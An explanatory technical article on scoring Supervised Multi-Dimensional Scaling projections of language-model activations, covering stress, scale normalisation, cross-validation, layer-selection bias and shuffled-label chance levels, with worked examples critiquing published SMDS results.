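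4. **Find the eigenvectors.** An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table, used as a matrix, multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. Here (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2, and the other eigenvalues are 0. SMDS scales each eigenvector so that its squares add up to its eigenvalue, which is already the case here, and uses it as one coordinate. The targets are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are four points on a circle. Tiblias and colleagues keep three eigenvectors, so each date also gets a third coordinate, which is 0.

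5. **Fit the projection.** Ridge regression, with its penalty α set to 0.1, finds the W that brings the projected training activations close to their targets. If X is the table of centred activations and Y the table of centred targets, the solution is W = YᵀX(XᵀX + 0.1 I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

6. **Compute the stress.** W projects activations that played no part in the fit, and the formula for S compares their distances with those of the circle.

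The fifth step is an ordinary linear probe, except that its targets come from a distance function. For a circle, a researcher could skip the second to fourth steps and write the targets directly, as in the circular probe of Engels and colleagues. The eigenvectors are useful when a hypothesis specifies distances but not positions.

### Three measures of error

Tiblias and colleagues describe SMDS as minimising a different quantity from the one in the fifth step:

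L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)².

Minimising L takes a lot of computation, so they use the regression instead. Stress is a third measure, since it uses distances where L uses squared distances. Ignoring the ridge penalty, all three are zero when W maps every activation exactly to its place in the shape, but they can rank two imperfect projections differently.

One reason is that L puts more weight on errors in long distances. A pair that should be 2 apart and is 2.1 apart adds 0.168 to L, while a pair that should be 0.5 apart and is 0.6 apart adds only 0.012. Each adds 0.01 to the numerator of stress.

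The regression differs from L more fundamentally, because it compares positions rather than distances. When an activation carries little information about the date, the regression minimises its expected error by predicting a point near the centre of the circle. Spreading such points out would do better on L, since even random positions get the typical distance roughly right. So the regression should be a close substitute for L only when the activations carry a lot of information about the label. Stress measures the projection that SMDS produces, so a good score is still valid, but a poor score could partly reflect the choice of regression.

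### Scoring a squashed circle

Suppose the projection gets the first coordinate of each of the four dates right but halves the second, so it places the dates at (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (−1, 0) and (0, −0.5).

| Pairs | Required distance | Projected distance | Squared error, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring pairs | 1.414 | 1.118 | 0.351 |
| 1 January and 2 July | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 April and 1 October | 2 | 1 | 1 |

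The squared errors add up to 1.351. The squared required distances add up to 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 16. Stress is therefore 1.351/16 = 0.084, and the score is 2.47.

The published score for the circle on dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is almost the same, at 2.50 (a stress of 0.082). So a score of that size can come from a clearly visible distortion. But the model's circle may not be squashed, because random scatter around a perfectly round circle can produce the same score.

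### Sensitivity to scale

Suppose the projection reproduces the circle perfectly but makes every distance 10 percent too short. Each error is a tenth of the required distance, so stress is 0.1² = 0.01 and the score is 4.6, even though the shape is correct.

If every date landed on the same point, stress would be exactly 1. Stress can exceed 1, for example when a perfect circle is stretched to more than twice its size. Published scores sometimes fall below zero. On the task about how often people do things, the discrete circle scored −0.48 in Qwen2.5-3B, which corresponds to a stress of 1.6.

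Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, showed that changing the scale of maps can change how methods rank. They made two-dimensional maps of 22 datasets using MDS, t-SNE (which prioritises keeping neighbours together over preserving long distances) and random placement of points. A sensible measure should rank MDS first and the random map last. Normalised stress did this in only 4.2 percent of cases, and it rated the random map above t-SNE in 83.3 percent. When they enlarged all the maps tenfold, the random map came first in 79.2 percent of cases.

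Kruskal's stress doesn't have this problem, because it divides by the map's own distances, which grow in proportion to the error. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) draws the same distinction and suggests that normalised stress was first used as a quantity for an algorithm to minimise, and only later to grade results.

The correction that Smelser and colleagues propose is to multiply all the map distances by whatever factor makes stress smallest. That factor is

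a = Σ (original distance × map distance) / Σ (map distance)².

The denominator in their paper contains the squared original distances, but this appears to be a mistake, because setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above. The corrected measure, scale-normalised stress, produced the expected ranking in 90.8 percent of cases at either size. Smelser and colleagues also applied it to maps from an earlier survey. t-SNE ranked last of five methods on 12 of 17 datasets under normalised stress, and second on 12 under scale-normalised stress.

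For the squashed circle, a = 12.32/10 = 1.23. Enlarging the projection by that factor lowers stress from 0.084 to 0.051, and the remaining stress comes from the shape alone.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to SMDS. The maps that Smelser and colleagues compared were in arbitrary units, whereas SMDS fits W to targets whose size the distance function determines. Differences in size between candidate shapes don't matter either. Doubling the radius of the target circle would double every weight in W and every projected and required distance, leaving stress unchanged.

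But SMDS can still shrink a shape, because regression predictions vary less than the quantities they predict. Suppose that, with plenty of data, the activations explain 81 percent of the variance in the target positions. The predicted positions have only 81 percent of the targets' variance, so the typical distance between them is √0.81, or 90 percent, of the typical distance between the targets. This alone raises the stress about as much as the 10 percent shrinkage above, and the scatter in the predictions raises it further. The ridge penalty also shrinks the shape a little more.

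Whether stress should count this shrinkage depends on the researcher's question. The shrinkage reflects how weakly the activations predict the label, so a measure of how precisely a model encodes dates should include it. But it could distort a comparison between a circle and a semicircle, because the amount of shrinkage may differ between them for reasons unrelated to shape. Tiblias and colleagues do not discuss scale. Reporting scale-normalised stress alongside ordinary stress would be an easy way to separate shrinkage from differences in shape. The factor a would have to be estimated from held-out activations, because a near-exact fit to the training data would make it close to 1. Estimating a single number this way leaves little room for overfitting.

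### The number of dimensions

In ordinary MDS the researcher can use stress to choose the number of dimensions, but in SMDS the candidate shapes largely determine it. A straight line needs one dimension and a circle needs two.

Clusters are harder to fit in few dimensions, because the distance function requires every cluster to be equally far from every other. A line can hold only two equidistant points, a plane three (the corners of an equilateral triangle), and three-dimensional space four (the corners of a regular tetrahedron). In general, m dimensions can hold at most m + 1. Tiblias and colleagues chose m = 3 because their tasks about seasons and phases of the day have four labels each.

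Even perfect activations get a poor score when the fit uses one dimension too few. For four seasons in a plane, three eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, so the method doesn't determine which two the software keeps. One choice flattens the tetrahedron into a square whose diagonals are the right length but whose sides are only 0.71 times that length, giving a stress of 0.057. Another choice leaves three seasons in an equilateral triangle and puts the fourth in the middle, giving a stress of 0.089. The scores are 2.86 and 2.42, and they differ only because the software kept different eigenvectors.

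Tiblias and colleagues tried m = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The results were stable for every shape except clusters, which improved with more dimensions. (The paper says that the stress of clusters "increases with m", but this appears to refer to the score, which is what the plot shows.) They recommend using the same m for all shapes for consistency. This is reasonable, but with m = 3 it puts clusters at a disadvantage when there are more than four labels, because three dimensions can hold at most four equidistant points. On the date task, where the labels can take 365 values, clusters scored between 0.46 and 0.59, far below every other shape. We can't infer much from this low score about whether activations for the same date bunch together.

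Some shapes cannot be fitted exactly in any number of dimensions. On a discrete circle of four seasons, for example, neighbours should be 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. If winter and summer are 2 apart and spring is 1 from each, spring must lie exactly halfway between them. The same is true of autumn, so spring and autumn would be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

The contradiction produces a negative eigenvalue in the algorithm. SMDS discards it and keeps a target in which opposite seasons are 2 apart, as required, but neighbours are 1.41 apart instead of 1. If the four seasons are equally common, a projection that matches this target exactly has a stress of 0.057 and a score of 2.86. A slightly smaller projection would score a little higher. When Tiblias and colleagues refitted SMDS on 500 resampled versions of their data, the discrete circle scored between 2.83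 and 3.05 on seasons in all seven models, while every other shape scored at least 5.9. The discrete circle's scores are close to the calculated 2.86, which suggests that they are low almost entirely because of its distance function.

In a separate experiment, Tiblias and colleagues used prompts about where people live and compared several distance functions for cities. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the straight-line distance through a globe scored 2.29 and the distance along its surface scored 2.12. Both describe the same globe, but straight-line distances in a projection can exactly match only the distances through it. The gap therefore isn't good evidence that the model represents one kind of distance rather than the other.

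## How is cross-validation applied to a fitted projection?

If a researcher holds out 50 of 500 activations, the held-out stress depends on which 50 were chosen. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts, called folds, and tests on each fold after fitting on the others, so every example is used for testing once. This procedure is routine for most measures of error but slightly unusual for stress, which is calculated from pairs of examples rather than single ones.

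### Ten folds, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 500 activations from one site, each labelled with a date, and wants a score for the circle.

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into ten folds of 50.
2. Set the first fold aside. Using only the other 450 examples, calculate the mean activation and subtract it, turn the required distances into target coordinates, and fit the projection W by ridge regression.
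3. Subtract the same mean from the 50 held-out activations and project them with W.
4. Measure the distance between every two of the 50 projected points, which makes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Compare these distances with the ones the circle requires for the same dates. The result is one value of stress.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other nine folds, fitting a new projection each time.
6. Average the ten scores.
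7. Shuffle the examples again, draw new folds and repeat the whole procedure. Five repetitions give 50 scores.

The other candidate shapes should go through the same folds, so that no shape gets an easier test set by luck.

The researcher can't pool the projected points from all ten folds and calculate a single stress. The target coordinates come from eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, and for a circle the orientation is arbitrary too, so January may land at the top in one fold and at the lower left in the next. Distances between points in the same fold are unaffected, but distances between points in different folds are meaningless. Stress therefore has to be calculated within each fold, which rules out leave-one-out cross-validation because each fold would contain only one point.

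As a result, one round of ten folds uses only 12,250 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Five rounds with independent shuffles use about 40 percent of them. Repetition also averages out some of the variation caused by the random splits, though it adds no new data.

The sixth step is slightly ambiguous because the average can be taken over the folds' stresses or over their scores. If two folds have stresses of 0.05 and 0.15, the average stress is 0.10, which corresponds to a score of 2.30, but the average of the two scores is 2.45. The average score is never lower than the score of the average stress, so a paper should state which it reports.

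### Why 1,225 pairs are not 1,225 observations

Each of the 50 held-out points belongs to 49 pairs, so if W badly misplaces one activation, as many as 49 distances are wrong at once. In three dimensions, the 50 points have 150 coordinates, but six degrees of freedom describe only the position and orientation of the whole cloud, which don't affect distances. The other 144 therefore determine all 1,225 distances.

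A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the error of each pair is the sum of two independent contributions, one from each point, and that each contribution has variance v. The error of one pair then has variance 2v, and the average of 1,225 independent pairs would have variance 2v/1,225. But the average over the actual pairs is twice the average of the 50 contributions, so its variance is 4v/50, which is 49 times as large. Treating the pairs as independent would therefore give a standard error seven times too small.

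Real errors in distance don't split so neatly into two parts, but the mistake goes in the same direction. The 50 points also share a single projection, so an unlucky fit affects all of them. The ten folds are not independent either, because any two training sets share 400 of their 450 examples. This overlap complicates any standard error calculated over folds.

### How the SMDS experiments split the data

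Tiblias and colleagues used ten folds repeated five times to compare their seven shapes. With 500 activations, this is the procedure described above. They aimed for at least 500 correctly answered prompts for each model and task, but some combinations may have had fewer. For example, the base version of Gemma-2-2B answered only about 330 of the 3,000 prompts correctly on the durations task, an accuracy of 0.11.

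The cross-validated scores of the best shapes were often too close to separate, so 500 rounds of bootstrapping were added. In each round, a new training set was drawn from the original data with replacement, so some examples appeared more than once and others not at all. The projection was fitted to this set and tested on the examples that had not been drawn, known as the out-of-bag examples. With 500 examples and 500 draws, the probability that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A typical round therefore fits the projection on about 316 different examples and tests it on the other 184.

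The bootstrap has larger test sets than ten-fold cross-validation (184 examples make about 16,800 pairs), but it fits each projection on less information, which probably explains its lower scores. On the seasons task, clusters were the best shape under both methods in all seven models tested with both, but they scored 0.16 to 0.56 lower in the bootstrap. Bootstrap and cross-validated scores for the same shape are therefore not interchangeable.

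Tiblias and colleagues used one 50/50 split for the plots and another to find the directions for their intervention experiment, in which they added noise to activations and measured the loss of accuracy. A single split is enough to plot held-out points, but it doesn't show how much the plot would change with another split.

The same research group, UKP Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has published the method as a Python package called smds. The example on the package's introductory page, *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, uses five folds and two dimensions, while the paper used ten folds and three dimensions. A second function repeats the cross-validation (ten times in the example) and tests whether the differences between shapes are significant. The user can change all of these settings.

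The example data on that page are 100 rows of random numbers with random labels, so they have no structure. Anyone who runs the code in order will still get a ranking of shapes and the name of the "best matching shape", although cross-validation should make all the scores poor.

### Errors made before the split

Cross-validation can't detect a mistake that affects the training and test data equally. A worked example for the package, UKP Lab's *Hour Manifold Discovery Experiment*, contains such a mistake. It tests 16 shapes on sentences such as "Scott ate lunch at 16:00", using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The experiment uses five datasets of 240 sentences, each with its own random seed, and splits each dataset into five folds, so testing all 16 shapes takes 400 fits.

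To find the activation for the hour, the code takes the first token that contains one of several strings, including "am", "pm" and "clock". But the sentences also include "William", "exam" and "program", which contain "am", so in about 7 percent of cases the code picks a token that comes before the hour. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activation at that token can't contain any information about the hour.

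A second problem affects the roughly one quarter of sentences written in the style of "3 o'clock in the afternoon". The code takes the activation at "clock", before GPT-2 processes "afternoon", so the activation can't be used to tell 3 p.m. from 3 a.m.

The choice of token may have influenced the result. In four of the five datasets, the winning shape was a trefoil knot, a closed loop that goes round its centre twice in 24 hours and so brings hours twelve apart fairly close together. GPT-2 might represent hours this way, partly because the numerals on a 12-hour clock repeat, but the choice of token would favour the same shape. The similar scores across the five datasets don't rule this out, because all five have the same flaw. Checking a few dozen of the extracted tokens by eye would have revealed it.

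### What has to stay inside the training folds

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the fitting step. To prevent it, the researcher has to repeat every data-dependent step within each set of training folds. Five such steps matter for a projection.

- Centring. Subtracting the mean of all 500 activations lets the test examples influence the fit, but only very slightly. The mean has no direct effect on stress, because it cancels out of the difference between two projected points.
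- Scaling. Some researchers divide each number in an activation by its standard deviation, or reduce the activations with PCA before fitting. Both steps should use the training examples only.
- The ridge penalty. Tiblias and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout, so nothing could leak. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest held-out stress has used the test data to fit the projection.
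- The number of dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues chose three because four equidistant clusters require it, which is a reason that doesn't depend on the scores.
- The layer. This is usually the most important of the five, because there are dozens of layers to choose from and they can differ a lot.

A related problem arises when the distance function depends on the range of the labels. The discrete circle distance, for example, uses the largest label, M. If the months are labeled 0 to 11 and a fold contains no December prompts, computing M from that fold gives 10 instead of 11, which puts January and November one step apart instead of two. M should therefore be set to 11, the largest label in the full calendar, for every fold.

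### Choosing the best layer

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers. Suppose they all represent dates equally well, and their measured scores differ only because of independent random noise. The highest of the 28 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value, so a researcher who reports it will overstate how well that layer represents dates. Searching three token positions as well raises the number of candidates to 84 and the bias to about 2.4 standard deviations.

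In practice the bias is smaller, because the scores are correlated. Each layer builds on the activations of the one before, and the researcher tests every layer on the same prompts. If the correlation between the scores of any two layers is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2 standard deviations to about 0.6. The bias is also smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest, since noise then has little influence on the choice.

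Tiblias and colleagues fitted SMDS at every layer, and their plots show the layer with the best score. The paper doesn't describe any separate data for choosing that layer. In one experiment, they fitted a projection to both the duration of an event and its starting date. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 20th layer scored best, at 2.17 with a standard error of 0.11. Two standard errors, about 0.23, is a rough upper limit on the bias from choosing the layer. That is much too small to explain the gap between 2.17 and the 0.47 they obtained with shuffled labels, but it is larger than some of the differences between shapes. On dates, in the same model, the circle scored only 0.06 higher than the discrete circle in the bootstrap. Choosing a layer inflates the scores of both shapes, so much of the bias should cancel out of the difference, though it will cancel completely only if the two scores are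 equally noisy.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias by choosing the layer without using the test fold. For each of the ten outer folds, the researcher divides the 450 training examples into five inner folds of 90. At every layer, the researcher fits a projection to 360 examples, tests it on the other 90, and averages the results over the five inner folds. The researcher then picks the layer with the best average, fits a new projection there to all 450 examples, and tests it once on the outer fold of 50.

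This takes 141 fits per outer fold, or 1,410 per shape for one round of ten. Each fit is a ridge regression with an exact formula, so the amount of computation is manageable. The selected layer may differ between outer folds. The average score then describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a shape, rather than any one layer, so the selected layers are worth reporting. Researchers should also choose the layer separately for each candidate shape, because testing every shape at the layer where the circle does best gives the circle an advantage.

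A simpler option is to report the scores for all layers. Another is to fix one layer in advance, as UKP Lab did with the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers, though this risks missing the layer where the shape is clearest. Researchers using synthetic prompts can also easily generate a separate batch for choosing the layer. Most tasks in the SMDS experiments had 2,000 or 3,000 prompts, and the analysis used at most 500 activations, so plenty of data was left over for the more accurate models.

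### New sentences or new dates?

Even with the right layer and a clean separation of folds, the test examples may share their labels with the training examples. If 450 training examples are spread evenly over the 365 days of the year, the probability that a given date is among them is

1 − (364/365)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.71.

About 71 percent of the test prompts contain a date that the projection was fitted to, and about 98 percent contain a date within one day of such a date. The duration prompts use only 35 different expressions, such as "10 days" and "18 months", so nearly every duration in a test fold also occurs in the training folds. The same is true of the hours in the GPT-2 example, where about 87 percent of the test sentences share both the hour and its format (such as "3pm") with a training sentence. A random split therefore mostly tests the projection on new sentences that contain values it was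 fitted to.

This matters because the order of the dates might come from the projection, not the model. A model could store every date as a separate point, with no relation between 16 January and 17 January. Because activations have more dimensions than there are dates, W could still send each training date to its correct place on the circle. Held-out sentences about those dates would land in the correct place too, and sentences about other dates would land near the centre. With no other noise, stress on a random split would be about 0.18, a score of 1.7, even though the model doesn't represent the order of the dates.

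The bootstrap fits on fewer distinct examples, so only 58 percent of the test dates would also appear in the fitting data, and a model that represented the dates as an unordered list would score about 1.2. The circle scored between 1.86 and 2.86 in the seven models that Tiblias and colleagues bootstrapped, so an unordered list can't explain their results.

A model could produce these scores even if it had only one point for each month, in no particular order, and did not represent the day. Every month occurs in the training data, so W can arrange the twelve unrelated points in any pattern. If W put each date at the middle of its month on the circle, the score would be about 4.5, well above the real scores. Noise would lower it, so a score between 1.86 and 2.86 is compatible with a model that has no order for the months, where the order comes from fitting W to the labels.

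The ring of dates could still be real. Gupta and colleagues found a ring of weekdays using PCA, which ignores the labels, so the labels can't have produced the order of the days. Months may well be similar, but a random split can't provide the evidence for their order.

### Stricter splits

To test a fitted projection on new values, the researcher has to decide what the training and test data may share, and assign each group of examples to a single fold.

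| What each fold holds out | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Any 50 of the 500 prompts | The projection works for other names and actions |
| Whole label values | Every prompt about 16 January | It works for dates that it was not fitted to |
| Prompt templates | Every prompt with a certain wording | It does not depend on one way of writing the question |
| Contiguous ranges | Every prompt about a date in January | The other eleven months predict where January belongs |

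For dates, holding out single values is only a little stricter than a random split. When 16 January is held out, the training data will usually include 15 or 17 January, and certainly other dates with the word "January". The test is much harder for a concept with few values, such as the days of the week, because a projection fitted only on the other six days has to place Thursday.

Clusters also can't pass a test on held-out values. If a projection W has been fitted to spring, summer and autumn, winter should be equally far from all three under the cluster hypothesis, but the fit doesn't determine which direction in activation space W should use for it. Clusters will therefore score badly even if the model does keep the four seasons apart. Holding out values is a fair way to compare shapes only if each shape predicts where a missing value should go.

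Templates can be held out only when a task has more than one. The prompts in the SMDS experiments vary in their names, actions and dates, but Tiblias and colleagues kept the same sentence structure within each task, so they would have needed new prompts to run this test. The GPT-2 example has four ways of writing the time. Fitting on three and testing on the fourth would show whether "3pm" and "15:00" have the same place on one shape, but UKP Lab divided the sentences without regard to format. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used this kind of split with ordinary probes, keeping whole types of scenario out of training.

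Contiguous ranges are the most demanding of the four for a calendar, and they require a different stress calculation. If the test fold contains only January, the required distances between test points are short. Their average square is about 45 times smaller than for dates from the whole year, so the same scatter produces a stress at least 45 times as large. Stress within the fold would also stay the same if all of January landed on the July side of the circle, because the distances between January dates would not change. Measuring the distances from each held-out point to the training points, or to the target positions of the other months, solves this by showing whether January has landed between December and February.

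In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes for places and dates with one block of data left out at a time, such as all the places in one country, and tested them on the missing block. The probes did worse than when the block was in the training data, but better than chance.

Holding out a range at the end of a scale tests extrapolation, which can separate shapes that a random split can't easily tell apart. Suppose a researcher fits a line and a logarithmic line to durations of up to a year, then tests them on longer ones. Measured from one day, four years should be four times as far away as one year on the line, but only 1.24 times as far on the logarithmic line. The existing duration prompts would allow only a rough test, since they contain just four different lengths above a year.

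## What stress should be expected when there is no structure?

A probe that guesses between four seasons is right a quarter of the time, so an accuracy of 60 percent is easy to judge. Stress has no such obvious reference point. The chance level of a candidate shape is the score it gets when the activations carry no information about the labels. It is usually above zero, the score for projecting every activation to the same point, and is almost twice as high for a circle as for a line. A shape can therefore rank first just because its chance level is higher.

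### Shuffled labels

Tiblias and colleagues measured chance levels with a shuffled-label control. For each task, they took the shape that had scored best in the main experiment, randomly reassigned the labels to the activations, and ran five-fold cross-validation. They did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. The table gives the range of scores across these models.

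| Task | Shape | Shuffled labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 0.81 to 1.00 | 1.93 to 2.93 |
| Seasons | Four clusters | 0.86 to 1.00 | 5.51 to 8.16 |
| Warm or cold month | Two clusters | 0.21 to 0.38 | 6.05 to 7.34 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 0.45 to 0.52 | 2.50 to 3.00 |
| Historical events | Semicircle | 0.48 to 0.74 | 1.54 to 1.97 |
| How often people do things | Logarithmic line | 0.24 to 0.52 | 3.41 to 3.71 |
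| Times of day (Llama, Qwen) | Circle | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Times of day (Gemma) | Semicircle | 0.68 | 1.15 |
| Phases of the day | Four clusters | 0.90 to 1.00 | 5.67 to 7.87 |

Tiblias and colleagues conclude that SMDS does not force a structure onto activations that have none. On most of these tasks, the gap between scores with real and shuffled labels is large enough to make this hard to dispute, but chance accounts for a good part of some scores. For example, the circle for dates in Llama scored 1.93 with real labels and 0.995 with shuffled ones. Because the score is logarithmic, this means stress was about 2.5 times lower with the real labels.

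The control covers only the winning shape for each task, so it doesn't show what the losing shapes would have scored by chance. The published results also don't include error margins or the number of shuffles for the control.

### Why chance is not zero

The paper doesn't explain why the shuffled scores take these values. The derivation below is new and no reviewer has checked it, but it agrees well with the published controls.

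A random scatter of points is wrong about which pairs should be close together, but its distances can still be about right on average, and this lowers the stress. Let D be the projected distance between two held-out points and d the distance that the shape requires. If the activations carry no information about the labels, D and d are independent. Multiplying every projected distance by a factor a gives an expected stress of

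S(a) = [a² mean(D²) − 2a mean(D) mean(d) + mean(d²)] / mean(d²).

The middle term is a product of two means because D and d are independent. Stress is lowest when a = mean(D) mean(d) / mean(D²), and its value there is

S = 1 − [mean(D)² / mean(D²)] × [mean(d)² / mean(d²)].

Each bracket is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all the distances are the same. Chance stress is therefore low when neither the projected distances nor the required ones vary much.

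The first bracket depends on the shape and dimension of the cloud that the held-out points form. A line has one target coordinate, so its cloud is one-dimensional. A circle gives a two-dimensional cloud, and four clusters give a three-dimensional one. If the cloud is round and Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction), the first bracket is 2/π = 0.637 in one dimension, π/4 = 0.785 in two and 8/(3π) = 0.849 in three. It rises with dimension because random points often fall very close together on a line, but do so less often in a plane and even less often in space.

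The second bracket depends on the shape and how the labels are distributed. For labels spread evenly along a line of length 1, the mean distance is 1/3 and the mean squared distance is 1/6, so the bracket is 2/3. For a circle it is 8/π² ≈ 0.811. For K clusters of equal size it is 1 − 1/K, because that fraction of pairs should be at distance 1 and the rest at distance 0.

| Shape | First bracket | Second bracket | Lowest chance stress | Highest chance score |
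|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.637 | 0.667 | 0.576 | 0.55 |
| Semicircle | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.471 | 0.75 |
| Circle | 0.785 | 0.811 | 0.363 | 1.01 |
| Two clusters | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.38 |
| Four clusters | 0.849 | 0.750 | 0.363 | 1.01 |

The semicircle needs an extra step because its targets vary 2.3 times as much in one direction as in the other. A projection fitted to shuffled labels stretches the cloud in the same proportion, so the first bracket lies between the values for one and two dimensions. The circle and the four clusters have the same chance score by coincidence.

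All 24 shuffled scores are at or below these values, and many are close. Llama's scores were 0.995 for the circle, 0.998 for four seasons and 0.376 for two clusters. On historical events, the semicircle scored 0.72 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen, against a calculated 0.75. On durations, the logarithmic line scored slightly below the calculated 0.55, but the logarithms of the durations in the prompts are not evenly spread. If they followed a bell curve, the calculated score would be 0.52.

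Gemma's scores are often lower, most likely because of scale. The calculation assumes that the projected distances have the best possible size, which SMDS does not guarantee. If they are c times the best size, stress rises by (c − 1)² times the product of the two brackets. Distances 36 percent too large or too small would produce Gemma's 0.81 for the circle.

The chance score depends on the settings of the analysis. With random labels and unlimited training data, W would shrink to zero, and so would the chance score. With few examples, W fits chance patterns, which scatter the held-out points. For activations made of 3,072 independent random numbers, the calculation gives a chance score for the circle of about 0.63 with 400 training examples (500 examples split into five folds) and 0.67 with 450 (ten folds). The chance score for the real activations was closer to 1.01, presumably because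 those activations vary mainly in a smaller number of directions, which makes W overfit more. If W overfits badly enough, the held-out points scatter too widely and the score can fall below zero. A fixed table of chance scores therefore cannot replace a control run with the same activations, folds and ridge penalty as the main analysis.

### When chance decides the ranking

In an SMDS task about times of day, a typical prompt describes three people napping at different times, adds "It is now 19:37", and asks who napped last. The circle ranked first of the seven shapes at the final prompt token in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the shapes have bootstrap scores close to what chance alone would give.

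| Shape | Bootstrap score | Highest chance score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.557 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Semicircle | 0.813 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Circle | 1.134 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

The circle beats the line by 0.58, but 0.46 of that is the difference between their chance scores. In the shuffled-label control, which used five folds instead of the bootstrap, the circle scored only 0.066 higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones. There may be a very small amount of information about the time. Even a perfect ring with the hours in random order would score 1.07, because points on a ring vary slightly less in distance than points in a round cloud.

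Tiblias and colleagues report that SMDS found no well-organised shape at this site, but a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the time expression. They suggest that the two times in each prompt interfere with each other, or that the final token doesn't store the time. Their table of best shapes still lists the circle for this task, and it ranks significantly ahead of the alternatives in their tests. More resampling can't correct this ranking, because the circle has the same advantage in every fold and bootstrap round.

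A simple remedy is to subtract each shape's chance score and compare what is left. This can change the result even when the activations clearly encode the concept. On dates, the circle had the highest bootstrap score in all seven models, beating the semicircle by 0.07 to 0.23. But the circle's chance score is 0.26 higher than the semicircle's. After subtraction, the semicircle comes first in all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.19.

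The calculation shows that the circle's lead on dates is small enough for chance to explain, but it is not good evidence that dates lie on a semicircle. The subtraction uses calculated chance scores at the best scale, and Gemma's shuffled score for the circle was 0.2 below the calculated one, a gap larger than any of these margins. Settling the question would require running the shuffled-label control for every shape, including those that lost.

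The circle's advantage over the line is larger when the activations carry plenty of information than it is at chance. Suppose the projected points miss their targets by small random errors that are equally large in every direction. An error in one point's position changes its distance to another point much only through the part in the direction of the other point. That part is the whole error on a line, but only about half of it on a circle. If regression explains 90 percent of the variance in the targets of both shapes, stress will be about 0.10 for the line and 0.05 for the circle, a difference of 0.69 in score, compared with 0.46 at chance.

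Subtracting chance can't help when the labels don't distinguish the shapes. With only two labels, as in the task about warm and cold months, every shape except the circle requires two points some distance apart. The circle's required distances are all zero there. In the ten-fold results, clusters scored best in four models, the logarithmic semicircle in three and the logarithmic line in one, but which of these shapes won is not evidence about the geometry of the activations. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for features with two values. The high scores show that the activations separate warm months from cold ones, which a classifier's accuracy would show more directly.

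### Random data in older research on scaling

Researchers who used ordinary MDS also had difficulty deciding which stress values were good. In 1964, Kruskal suggested as a rule of thumb that 20 percent is poor, 10 percent fair, 5 percent good and 2.5 percent excellent. His version of stress is roughly the square root of the one used in SMDS, so 20 percent corresponds to an SMDS score of 3.2. In the ten-fold results, the circle for dates was better than poor by this standard in only one of the eight models.

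The rule was a poor guide even for the data it was meant for. *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R* (Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, 2022) explains that stress grows with the number of points being mapped. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of coordinates available to fit them, so a large map has higher stress than a small one even if the data are equally well structured. *The trouble with stress* (Dexter et al., 2018) warns that guidelines ignoring sample size may lead researchers with large datasets to add too many dimensions, split up their data or give up on the method. Held-out stress largely avoids this problem because W is fixed before testing, so adding test points doesn't make the fit harder, and the number of training examples matters instead.

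In the 1970s, researchers tried to replace the rule of thumb with simulations. They filled tables with random distances, ran MDS on each and recorded the average stress for a given number of points and dimensions. Real data passed if their stress was more than two standard deviations below that average. Mair and colleagues apply this test to nine ratings of managers (three traits, each rated by superiors, peers and the managers themselves). A two-dimensional map failed because its stress was 0.241, above the cutoff of 0.22 from 500 random tables.

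Real datasets rarely fail like this because stress varies very little between random tables, as Spence and Ogilvie pointed out in 1973. Completely random distances are also an unrealistic comparison, since nearly all real data have some structure.

*Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding* (Mair, Borg and Rusch, 2016) recommends permutation tests, which shuffle the real data instead of generating new data. Shuffling the distances between the nine ratings 500 times gave a p-value of 0.294, so the managers' map fit no better than many maps of shuffled data. A map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress among survivors of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake had a stress value of 0.184 and a p-value below 0.001. Kruskal's rule would rate that map closer to poor than to fair, but shuffled data would rarely fit as well.

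The same test is easy to run with SMDS. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, including any choice of layer, and counts the number of shuffles b that score at least as well as the real labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The extra computation is modest because shuffling changes only the targets. The most computationally demanding step of the ridge regression, inverting a matrix that depends on the activations, is needed only once for each fold and layer.

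For the projection they fitted jointly to durations and starting dates, Tiblias and colleagues instead compared real and shuffled scores with a Wilcoxon test, and obtained p = 0.031 for all three models. That is 1/32 to three decimal places, the smallest value a one-sided test on five pairs can give, so they probably compared five folds. If so, the p-value could not have been lower, however large the gap between real and shuffled scores.

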